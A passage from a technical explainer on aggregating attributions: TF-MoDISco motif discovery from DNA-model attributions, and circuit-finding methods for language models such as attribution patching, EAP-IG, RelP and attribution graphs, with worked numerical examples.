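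The list of proxies comes with a record of which proxy best predicts each example and how large the remaining error is. This record is much more informative about one person than a mean absolute attribution, which only limits how many people can have a large score. If an applicant's error is large, the analyst knows that the global explanation doesn't apply to that applicant.

The link is weaker for new examples. In their tests, Seppäläinen and colleagues gave each new example the proxy of its nearest neighbour in the original data. Suppose a new applicant has an income of $20,000, savings of $25,000 and two missed payments. The nearest neighbour is D, whose proxy predicts a score of 3.5, but the lender's model gives 2 because these savings are above the cap. Running the model would reveal the error, so this check is usually worth doing when the model is available.

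Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT don't fit into this framework directly, because a list of attributions such as (2, 6, −4) doesn't provide a rule for predicting the model's output on other inputs. DeepLIFT's multipliers could provide one if used as slopes from the baseline, but Seppäläinen and colleagues did not test this.

A proxy can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. If each applicant in a group had savings equal to their income, $5x_1$ would predict their scores just as well as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, even though it leaves out savings. Changing one applicant's savings and running the lender's model again would show which formula is right.

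## Discovering DNA motifs from many attributions

GAM, SpRAy and ExplainReduce group whole examples. With DNA, the analyst has to group pieces of examples instead, because one sequence can contain several important patterns, and each can appear anywhere in it.

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. Each protein prefers a pattern, or motif, but usually tolerates some variation, so biologists describe a motif by how often each letter occurs at each position. Laboratory experiments can map where in the genome a protein binds. Researchers train a network to predict whether the protein binds to a given stretch of DNA, often a few hundred letters long. They then want to know which motifs the network has learned.

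Averaging attributions by position hides a motif that appears in different places in different sequences. Suppose each of 1,000 sequences is 200 letters long and contains GATA once, at a random place. Each letter of GATA scores 1 and all other letters score 0. The average score is then about 0.02 at almost every position. Averaging by letter is little better, because it shows only that A, G and T matter more than C.

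Researchers have tried to read motifs from the filters in a network's first layer, which are small pattern detectors that slide along the sequence. But a network can spread one motif over several filters and layers, so a single filter may show only a fragment. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) instead starts from local attributions, which combine information from the whole network. TF-MoDISco cuts out the high-scoring segments, groups similar ones and averages each group into a motif.

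### Scores for letters that are not in the sequence

The network receives each letter in one-hot encoding, as four numbers, with 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. Gradient times input gives the three absent letters a score of zero, but the gradient for an absent letter estimates what that letter would score if it replaced the one that is there. Shrikumar and colleagues call this estimate a hypothetical score, and found that TF-MoDISco gave better results when it used these scores as well as the actual ones.

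For DeepLIFT, the hypothetical score comes from the multipliers. If $m_b$ is the multiplier for letter $b$ at some position and $r_b$ is the baseline's value for that letter, the hypothetical score for letter $h$ is

$$H_h = m_h - \sum_b r_b m_b$$

The actual attribution is the hypothetical score of the letter that is present. The formula adds up the contributions of all four numbers and gives the total to one letter, because changing a letter changes more than one of them.

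Hypothetical scores are estimates, because changing the letter might change the multipliers. In silico mutagenesis avoids this problem by making every possible single-letter change and rerunning the network each time. That takes 1,500 extra runs for a sequence of 500 letters, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. In silico mutagenesis also gives no credit to either of two copies of a motif when one copy is enough, just as removing one input of $\min(1, a + b)$ leaves the output at 1 when $a = b = 1$.

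### Choosing a baseline for DNA

A blank baseline has zeros for all four letters. Another option is to use the frequency of each letter, either 0.25 for all four or their actual frequencies in the background DNA. Suppose a linear network has multipliers of 3 for A, 0 for C, 1 for G and 0 for T at one position. The hypothetical scores are then:

| Baseline | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
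| Equal frequencies | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The blank baseline has a flaw that the other two avoid. Suppose we add 2 to all four weights at this position and subtract 2 from the network's bias. Every real sequence has exactly one letter here, so the network's output stays the same. But the score for A rises from 3 to 5 with the blank baseline, while it stays the same with the other two because the frequencies add up to 1.

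Plain gradients have the same flaw. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) proposes taking the average of the four gradients at each position and subtracting it from each of them. In a linear network, this gives exactly the scores in the equal-frequencies row.

No real sequence contains 0.3 of an A, so the network may respond oddly to a baseline made of frequencies. Many analysts therefore shuffle the example itself, which keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring letters but breaks up the motifs. They use several shuffles as baselines and average the results with DeepSHAP. This seems the safest choice for finding motifs, but it hides one kind of shortcut. If a network relied only on the overall share of G and C, its output would be the same for the shuffled sequences, and the attributions would add up to zero.

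### Cutting out the important segments

TF-MoDISco slides a window along each sequence and adds up the scores inside it. To decide which totals are high enough, it compares them with a null distribution of totals that could arise by chance. The analyst can supply these chance totals by computing attributions for shuffled sequences. Otherwise, the program treats small scores as mostly noise and fits a Laplace distribution to them. It then draws the chance totals from this distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails.

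The program then estimates a false discovery rate, the share of selected windows that are probably noise. It gives the real and chance windows equal total weight and fits a curve for the proportion of real windows at each score. The curve can only rise as the score gets further from zero. If chance windows make up 15 percent of the weight at a certain score, the estimated share of noise there is 15 percent. The analyst chooses an acceptable share, which sets the threshold.

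By default, though, the program also requires 3 to 20 percent of windows to pass. If fewer do, it lowers the threshold until 3 percent pass, and the false discovery rate the analyst chose no longer applies. Even a network that had learned nothing would therefore yield some segments, so it is worth checking whether the program adjusted the threshold.

In each sequence, TF-MoDISco takes the highest-scoring window, adds some letters on either side, discards windows that overlap the result by more than half, and repeats. The segments it cuts out are called seqlets. If the network has several outputs, such as the binding of different proteins, the program first sorts the seqlets by which outputs they raise or lower.

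### Comparing and aligning seqlets

Comparing every pair of seqlets closely would take too long, because 20,000 seqlets form about 200 million pairs. TF-MoDISco first compares seqlets quickly, using the short letter combinations in each one. It then compares each seqlet closely with only its 500 nearest neighbours, which requires at most 10 million close comparisons.

The close comparison uses a measure called continuous Jaccard similarity. For two lists of scores $v$ and $w$, it is

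$$J(v, w) = \frac{\sum_i \min(|v_i|, |w_i|)\,\text{sign}(v_i)\,\text{sign}(w_i)}{\sum_i \max(|v_i|, |w_i|)}$$

Continuous Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical lists and −1 for exact opposites. Shrikumar and colleagues chose it because ordinary correlation depends too much on the largest scores. Their example is the list (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). Its correlation with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) is 0.98, although the two agree at only one position. Its correlation with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) is 0.87, although those two agree at six of seven positions. Continuous Jaccard similarity scores the second list higher, at 7/11 compared with 4/11 for the first.

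This made-up example compares two short seqlets using only their actual scores. The first is CGATAG, with scores 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the second is GATAAC, with scores 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1. Scores count towards the numerator only where the letters match.

| Position of the second seqlet | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place to the left | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
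| Level with the first | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One place to the right | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |

The program also tries the second seqlet as it would read on DNA's opposite strand. A pairs with T and C with G, and the opposite strand is read in reverse, so GATAAC becomes GTTATC. This version's best similarity to the first seqlet is 0.25, so the program keeps the alignment with a similarity of 0.67 and averages the scores in each column.

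| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seqlet | C 1 | G 2 | A 3 | T 2 | A 2 | G 0 | |
| Second seqlet | | G 3 | A 3 | T 2 | A 1 | A 0 | C 1 |
| Average | C 1 | G 2.5 | A 3 | T 2 | A 1.5 | 0 | C 1 |

GATA stands out in the average. The C at either end comes from a single seqlet. With more seqlets, such letters would mostly average out or fall outside the part that TF-MoDISco keeps. In practice, TF-MoDISco also compares hypothetical scores, after scaling each seqlet's scores to the same total size.

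### Turning groups into motifs

TF-MoDISco groups the seqlets before aligning and averaging them. It treats them as points in a network, linked by their similarities, and looks for groups whose members are strongly linked. It also adjusts for how crowded each seqlet's neighbourhood is, because seqlets from weak motifs tend to match each other less closely than those from strong ones.

When Shrikumar and colleagues applied a standard algorithm, Louvain, directly to the similarities, the groups changed somewhat from run to run. The program therefore runs Louvain 200 times, measures how often each pair of seqlets ends up in the same group, and uses those frequencies to group the seqlets again. A newer option runs the Leiden algorithm from 50 random starting points and keeps the best result.

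The program then trims the ends of each motif, repeats the grouping, splits motifs that seem to combine two patterns, and merges near-duplicates. Many of the cutoffs are adjustable, and the default merging rules are based on what worked in practice rather than on theory. Two analysts could therefore get different numbers of motifs from the same attributions.

### How much the attribution method matters

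In 2017, the original DeepLIFT paper tested the method on simulated DNA, made by inserting motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences. The network was trained to detect each motif and the presence of both. For the last task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sometimes gave almost no credit to one of the motifs, even though the network needed both. Using RevealCancel in the later layer corrected this. The result fits the $\min(a, b)$ example, where Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller input. But the experiment evaluated scores on single sequences and did not test whether the errors would change a list of motifs.

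Karollus, Avsec and Gagneur came closer to testing that in *Predicting mean ribosome load for 5’UTR of any length using deep learning* (2021). Ribosomes build proteins by attaching to RNA molecules, which are working copies of genes. Their network takes the start of an RNA molecule and predicts how many ribosomes will be attached to it. They ran TF-MoDISco with gradient times input, using the plain gradients as hypothetical scores, and then repeated the analysis with DeepLIFT. Both methods produced the same motifs.

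That is a brief result from one network, but there is good reason to expect it, because each motif is an average of at least dozens of seqlets and often thousands. Random errors in the scores therefore mostly cancel, but systematic errors remain. For example, if a method never gave credit to TAL1's motif, there would be no seqlets to average.

A motif's rarity also doesn't lower its scores, because TF-MoDISco averages them only over the places where it found the motif. In the height-prediction benchmark, by contrast, rare variants may have scored lower because they were rare.

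### Checking motifs against databases and experiments

The quickest check is to compare the motifs with a database of known ones. In *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, Rakowski and Lippert (2026) trained a network to predict which genetic variants affect human traits, based on the DNA around them. DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco produced 161 patterns, of which 67 raised the prediction and 94 lowered it. Only 69 matched a known human motif. The other 92 could be undiscovered motifs, fragments of known ones or artefacts, and these can't be told apart by searching a database.

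A motif that matches no known motif can still be a discovery. CTCF is a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, and it binds DNA with 11 small parts called zinc fingers. Kaplow, Banerjee and Foo (2022), in *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF*, used data from an experiment that disabled one finger at a time. For each finger, they trained a network to predict where binding would weaken without it, then applied DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. For fingers 3 to 11, the motifs agreed with earlier findings. For finger 1, they found a new motif, GAGCCA, just after the main motif.

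Kaplow and colleagues then looked for the new motif in data not used in training. Some of these data came from repeatedly selecting the sequences that CTCF bound from a pool of DNA. The main motif followed by GAGCCA was much more common after the last round of selection than at the start. An earlier experiment had also shown that CTCF binds two sequences containing the first four letters of the new motif. This is good evidence that CTCF binds the new motif, but nobody had directly shown that finger 1 touches it in living cells.

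The most convincing check is to change the motif in a cell and measure what happens. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. Their network, BPNet, predicts where proteins bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. Their analysis suggested that some proteins help others bind more than they are helped in return. They then changed single letters in motifs with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the changes in binding confirmed this.

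Researchers can also test a network's predictions on a much larger scale without testing individual motifs. Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, used a network to design 51,000 DNA sequences, each meant to switch on a gene in only one of three cell types. They tested these in the laboratory alongside 24,000 natural sequences. Of the designs made without restrictions on motifs, 94.1 percent worked as intended, compared with 40.6 percent of natural sequences chosen by standard biological markers. Another set of designs avoided the motifs that the network had used most often, and 92.4 percent of those worked too. These results show that the network predicts well, but not which motifs made each design work.

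A motif can also matter in one setting but not in another. Karollus and colleagues found a new motif, GUCCCC (RNA has U in place of T), that was associated with fewer ribosomes in all of their artificial RNA datasets but showed no clear effect in natural genes. The network had learned something true about the random sequences it trained on. In their review, *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise treat attributions as evidence of what a model is sensitive to, not of where proteins bind or what a stretch of DNA does.

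### Rare motifs and retrained networks

TF-MoDISco breaks up any motif with fewer than 30 seqlets. It moves each of these seqlets to the most similar remaining motif if the similarity is above 0.2, so a rare version of a motif can be merged into a common one. The program also limits how many seqlets it groups, to save time. If it kept a random 20,000 out of 200,000, a motif with 200 seqlets would have about 20 left, and the program would break it up. An analyst who suspects a rare motif should raise the limit or run the program only on sequences likely to contain it.

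Retraining the network can change its motifs, just as it can change a feature ranking. Rakowski and Lippert trained five networks from different random starting points, and then a sixth to reproduce their average prediction. This makes the predictions more robust, but it doesn't show which motifs the five networks had in common. Finding the shared motifs would require running the whole procedure on each network and keeping the motifs that recur, which would take several times as much computation.

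### Motifs that work together

A list of motifs gives little information about how the network combines them. A network that needs two motifs together can produce the same list as one that uses them independently, just as the models $F$ and $G$ had identical global scores.

TF-MoDISco can capture a combination if the distance between its parts is fixed, because it then looks like one long motif. CTCF's main motif often has a second one before it, usually five or six letters away. For three of the zinc fingers, Kaplow and colleagues got the five-letter and six-letter versions as two separate motifs. Having a separate motif for each distance becomes impractical when the distance varies more. For example, the two halves of the motif for another protein, REST, can be next to each other or about 9 to 14 letters apart.

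Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *BaGGLS*, look for combinations after computing the attributions. Their method has four steps:

1. Scan each sequence for known motifs from a database.
2. Average the absolute attributions inside each match, which gives one score per motif.
3. Multiply the scores of each pair of motifs, which gives one score per combination.
4. Fit a regression that pushes most of the coefficients towards zero, and rank the motifs and combinations by the size of their coefficients.

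To test the method, Lemanczyk and colleagues put the REST motif into artificial sequences of 500 letters. They trained five networks and explained them using integrated gradients with a blank baseline. The candidates in the regression were 755 single motifs and 745 combinations. Across 45 test datasets for each network, the combination of REST's two halves ranked in the top 20 in 82.7 percent of cases. The individual halves did so in 68.4 and 76.6 percent. A random ranking would put any given candidate in the top 20 about 1.3 percent of the time.

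This result is promising, but it covers only one pair of motifs in artificial DNA. The method starts from a database of known motifs, so unlike TF-MoDISco, it can't find new ones. A high rank also doesn't prove that two motifs interact, because the product of their scores is large whenever both matter in the same sequence. Removing one motif and measuring whether the other's effect changes would test for an interaction directly.

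### Networks designed to show their motifs

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, argue that attributions are too noisy and unstable for finding motifs, and that clustering them takes too much computation and human attention. They say this process usually takes more than ten times as long as training the network. Their network, ARGMINN, makes its motifs readable from the first layer. During training, a penalty discourages two filters from responding to the same letters, so each filter tends to learn one whole motif. Later layers learn how the motifs combine.

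Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN with DeepSHAP followed by TF-MoDISco on simulated and real data. TF-MoDISco found many of the relevant motifs, but they were less accurate than ARGMINN's. It also found many duplicates and many patterns that matched no relevant motif.

These results count against TF-MoDISco as a way to learn biology, but not necessarily as a way to explain a network. ARGMINN's motifs describe ARGMINN, while attributions describe whichever network the analyst is studying. An ordinary network may really use patterns that aren't biological motifs. Tseng and colleagues found evidence of this in an ordinary network they trained to recognise binding sites for a protein called SPI1. Its accuracy fell from 88 percent to 55 percent when they tested it with sequences they had made that had no SPI1 motif but contained short strings that strongly activated its filters. A correct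 explanation of that network should include some of those strings, even though they would count as errors in a comparison with known motifs.

ARGMINN also shows how much a list of motifs can leave out. On simulated REST sequences, where the order and direction of the two halves mattered, it reached 90.9 percent accuracy. ExplaiNN, a simpler network that only adds up the strengths of separate motifs, reached 73.4 percent.

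ARGMINN may be the better choice for someone training a new network, if its predictions are good enough. On real data, its predictions were competitive with ordinary networks' but not better. Explaining an existing network still requires attributions.

### From motifs back to single sequences

TF-MoDISco records which seqlets make up each motif and where they came from, so an analyst can trace a motif back to individual sequences. The record omits segments that fell below the threshold and any that the program later discarded.

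Analysts usually look for every occurrence of a motif by scanning the sequences with a program such as FIMO. Scanning compares letters without using the network, so it also finds chance matches. If all four letters are equally common, GAGCCA or its opposite-strand version appears about once in every four random sequences of 500 letters. Scanning can also miss weak matches that the network uses because of the letters around them. When Tseng and colleagues gave FIMO the motifs that ARGMINN had learned, it located the true sites less accurately than ARGMINN did. A sensible compromise is to scan for the motif and keep only the matches where the local attributions are also high.

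Even a genuine match may do little to explain the prediction for that sequence. Rakowski and Lippert found patterns that raised the prediction and patterns that lowered it, and some of each matched the motif of the same protein, ARID3A. They swapped these patterns between sequences and ran the network again.

| Sequences | Average prediction before | After swapping in the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|
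| With a pattern that raises the prediction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| With a pattern that lowers the prediction | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The two groups' averages started 0.37 apart, and the swaps closed only about 16 percent of that gap in one direction and 8 percent in the other, so most of the difference must come from the rest of the sequence. Rakowski and Lippert conclude that changing the surrounding pattern can "disable" a variant but can't make the network treat a variant as important. The averages support the second claim better than the first, since the swap lowered the higher average only from 0.54 to 0.48, still far from the other group's 0.17. But the predictions became more spread out after the swap, so some sequences probably changed a lot more than the average.

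Changing a single letter can also change the scores of the letters around it. Karollus and colleagues looked at a variant in the gene HBB that can cause the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia and creates an extra signal for starting a protein. When they introduced the variant and ran the network again, the prediction changed greatly, and the high scores moved to the new signal and its surroundings. Start signals were among the motifs that TF-MoDISco had found, which explains why the new signal matters. But the attributions for the original sequence were highest elsewhere, so they would not have shown how important the letters around the variant could become.

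## Averaging attributions between the internal parts of language models

Researchers often change something inside a language model, instead of changing its input, to find out which of its parts produce a behaviour. These parts, or components, are usually attention heads, which move information between the words of a text, and MLPs, which process each word separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read from.

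Attributions for a language model's components are as easy to average across prompts as attributions for the columns of a table, because each component, such as the third attention head in layer 5, is the same component for every prompt.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests a component directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measuring the change in the output. A common test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For this prompt, the output measure $M$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

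This takes a separate run for everything the researcher wants to test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts would take about 32 million runs. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, and averages over the prompts:

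$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h(x'^{(n)}) - h(x^{(n)})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M(x^{(n)})}{\partial h}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the component's activation on the original prompt and $h(x')$ is its activation on the second prompt, which serves as the baseline. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially the gradient multiplied by the difference from a baseline. The order of subtraction is the reverse of that in integrated gradients, so a negative score means the component helped the model give the right answer.

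Suppose an attention head always raises the logit of whichever name came first, and the right answer is Mary on two prompts. The head helps on the prompt that begins "When Mary and John" and hurts on the one that begins "When John and Mary". Its activation is 2 on both prompts and 0 on the prompt each is paired with.

| First name in the prompt | Change in activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
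| Mary (right answer) | −2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| John (wrong answer) | −2 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Average | | | 0 |

If the output depends linearly on this head, activation patching gives the same −3 and 3, so the average is zero because the signs cancel, not because the gradient is wrong. Hanna and colleagues select connections by the absolute value of their scores, to keep those that consistently work against the right answer. But this head still scores zero if the averaging comes first, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the standard procedure in that order.

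### Where the gradient is flat

Attribution patching can also be wrong on a single prompt. Suppose $M = \min(1, h)$, where $h$ is the component's activation, and $h$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing the first activation with the second lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at $h = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to the connections, or edges, between components. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the next component's input. To deal with flat regions, Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the word vectors of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients over the blends:

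$$\hat c_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

In this formula, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs on the two prompts, $z_v$ is the receiving component's input, and $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the prompts' word vectors. $L$ is a loss, such as $-M$, which reverses the signs. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. If the activation in the example above rises evenly from 0 to 2 along the way, the five gradients of $M$ are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives an estimated effect of −0.8. More steps would bring the estimate closer to −1.

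EAP-IG also works when the output is measured by KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. At the original prompt this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP would score every edge zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients at the blended prompts, where they aren't zero.

On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from activation patching, and EAP's correlation was lower on every task. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the one from activation patching. EAP-IG matched more of activation patching's top edges than EAP did only when the list was short, up to about 50 edges.

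Those few edges matter most because researchers use the scores to pick out a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. They keep the circuit's edges, replace all other activations with those from the second prompt, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every activation replaced. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the input to the first MLP.

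On the sentences about Mary and John, neither gradient method got above about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied how language models balance parentheses, first tried edge attribution patching but went back to activation patching because the circuits weren't reasonably faithful.

### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

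Relevance patching (RelP) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) argue in *RelP* that gradients become noisy in large, deep networks. They also cite earlier researchers who blamed layer normalisation for some of the worst errors in the residual stream.

RelP changes the backward pass in three places:

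- It treats the number that layer normalisation divides by as a constant.
- For activation functions such as GELU, it uses $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope, as ε-LRP does.
- Where a network multiplies two computed quantities, it gives each one half the credit, so that the product doesn't count twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the correlations for attribution patching first and RelP second.

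| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
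| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where both methods were accurate. The results are less encouraging for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. Depth can't fully explain attribution patching's errors, since on MLP outputs it did better on the deeper GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small. All the prompts came from three sentence templates, so other tasks could give different results.

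RelP can also match integrated gradients with less computation. In a test of verb agreement on Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP needed only one backward pass.

None of this tests DeepLIFT itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite it as a related method but don't run it, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared it with activation patching in a language model. The comparison would be worth making because RelP's rules don't always solve the problem of flat gradients. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, so if a network computes $\min(1, h)$ as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h)$, RelP gives the component in the earlier example an attribution of zero, as attribution patching does. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would give it exactly −1, also with one backward pass.

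### One average can mix several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and identifying the object in a named box, to see what averaging does when a model handles different prompts in different ways. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing the top 5 percent of edges, and measured the circuits' faithfulness on new prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
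|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for boxes and the box circuit is nearly useless for addition, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed prompts gave a single circuit that did well on both. Averaging roughly halves the score of an edge that only one task uses, but the score can still be well above those of edges that neither task uses. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15 percent were also in the addition circuit only, 55 percent in the box circuit only and 28 percent in both. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for the whole dataset.

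The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of four tasks, for example by asking about the first box or the eighth, and tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Both circuits worked on both variants in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

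The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because one mechanism might include the other. The 7 pairs in which both circuits failed are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but even those circuits shared many edges. Their median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with about 0.55 for the other pairs.

Other researchers also disagree about how much circuits vary. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits are specific to the prompt even within a single task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports some evidence to the contrary. When two circuits from different types of input shared an edge, the edge's attribution was spread over the word positions in almost the same way in both, with a similarity of 0.978 to 0.990, where 1 means identical. However, this comparison leaves out the edges that only one circuit contains, where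 different mechanisms would be most visible.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, which is the same idea as GAM's clustering of input attributions. They found that circuits from different groups worked on different sets of prompts, but they treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms that need further testing.

### A graph for one prompt

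An attention head or MLP often does many unrelated jobs, so an average score for the whole component can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to break the MLPs' work into smaller units called features. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using only a few active features at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a sport.

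For each prompt, they build an attribution graph. The active features are its nodes, along with the input words, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly the source is active and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the target's total input with respect to the source. This is gradient times input between two internal features. To make it exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation fixed at their values for that prompt. The direct effects between features are then linear, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline would give the same edges.

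Holding attention fixed also means that the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. One example prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also came after "Aunt", which is the more interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this made their graphs essentially useless.

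They tested the graphs by removing one feature and measuring the change in another. The influence of one feature on another in the graph, through both direct and indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is fairly good evidence that a graph describes what happens on its own prompt, though the graphs were much worse at predicting effects many layers later. They measured this correlation only for graphs of single prompts, so it isn't evidence about whether an average of many graphs would predict the effects on a new prompt.

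### Weights that apply to every prompt

The transcoder also provides weights that don't depend on the prompt. When a source feature is active, it adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream at each of several layers, and the target responds to a fixed pattern of its own. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight $V_{st}$ as the match between the two:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

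The sum covers the layers between the source and the target. Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the source's activation gives the part of the graph's edge that passes directly through the residual stream. The edge also includes influence that travels through attention heads, which the virtual weight leaves out.

Most of the largest virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call these interference weights because they don't affect what the model does with ordinary text.

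One solution is to look only at features active in a narrow area. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 fed into features that make the model give a number ending in 5.

The other solution is to average over text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of the direct path, counting only places where the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to averaging the attribution graphs for many words. A second version, TWERA, gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active:

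$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

With TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. But the averages depend heavily on which features tend to be active together, and some connections with tiny virtual weights ranked near the top. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result therefore depends on the text the researcher chooses.

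More seriously, both averages miss inhibition. Suppose the target feature promotes the names of games, and its activations at four positions in a text are 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activations at the four positions | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tax | −3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not a game" | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the third position, nothing else activates the target, so it would be off with or without the tax feature. At the fourth, other features add 3 to the target's input and "not a game" subtracts 4, so the target would be active without that feature. Both averages give the two negative connections a score of zero, although the first is interference and the second keeps the target off.

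Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering by co-occurrence will miss weights through which one feature consistently keeps another from activating. They had found a case in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and this suppression helps explain when the model invents an answer.

### Combining graphs in 2026

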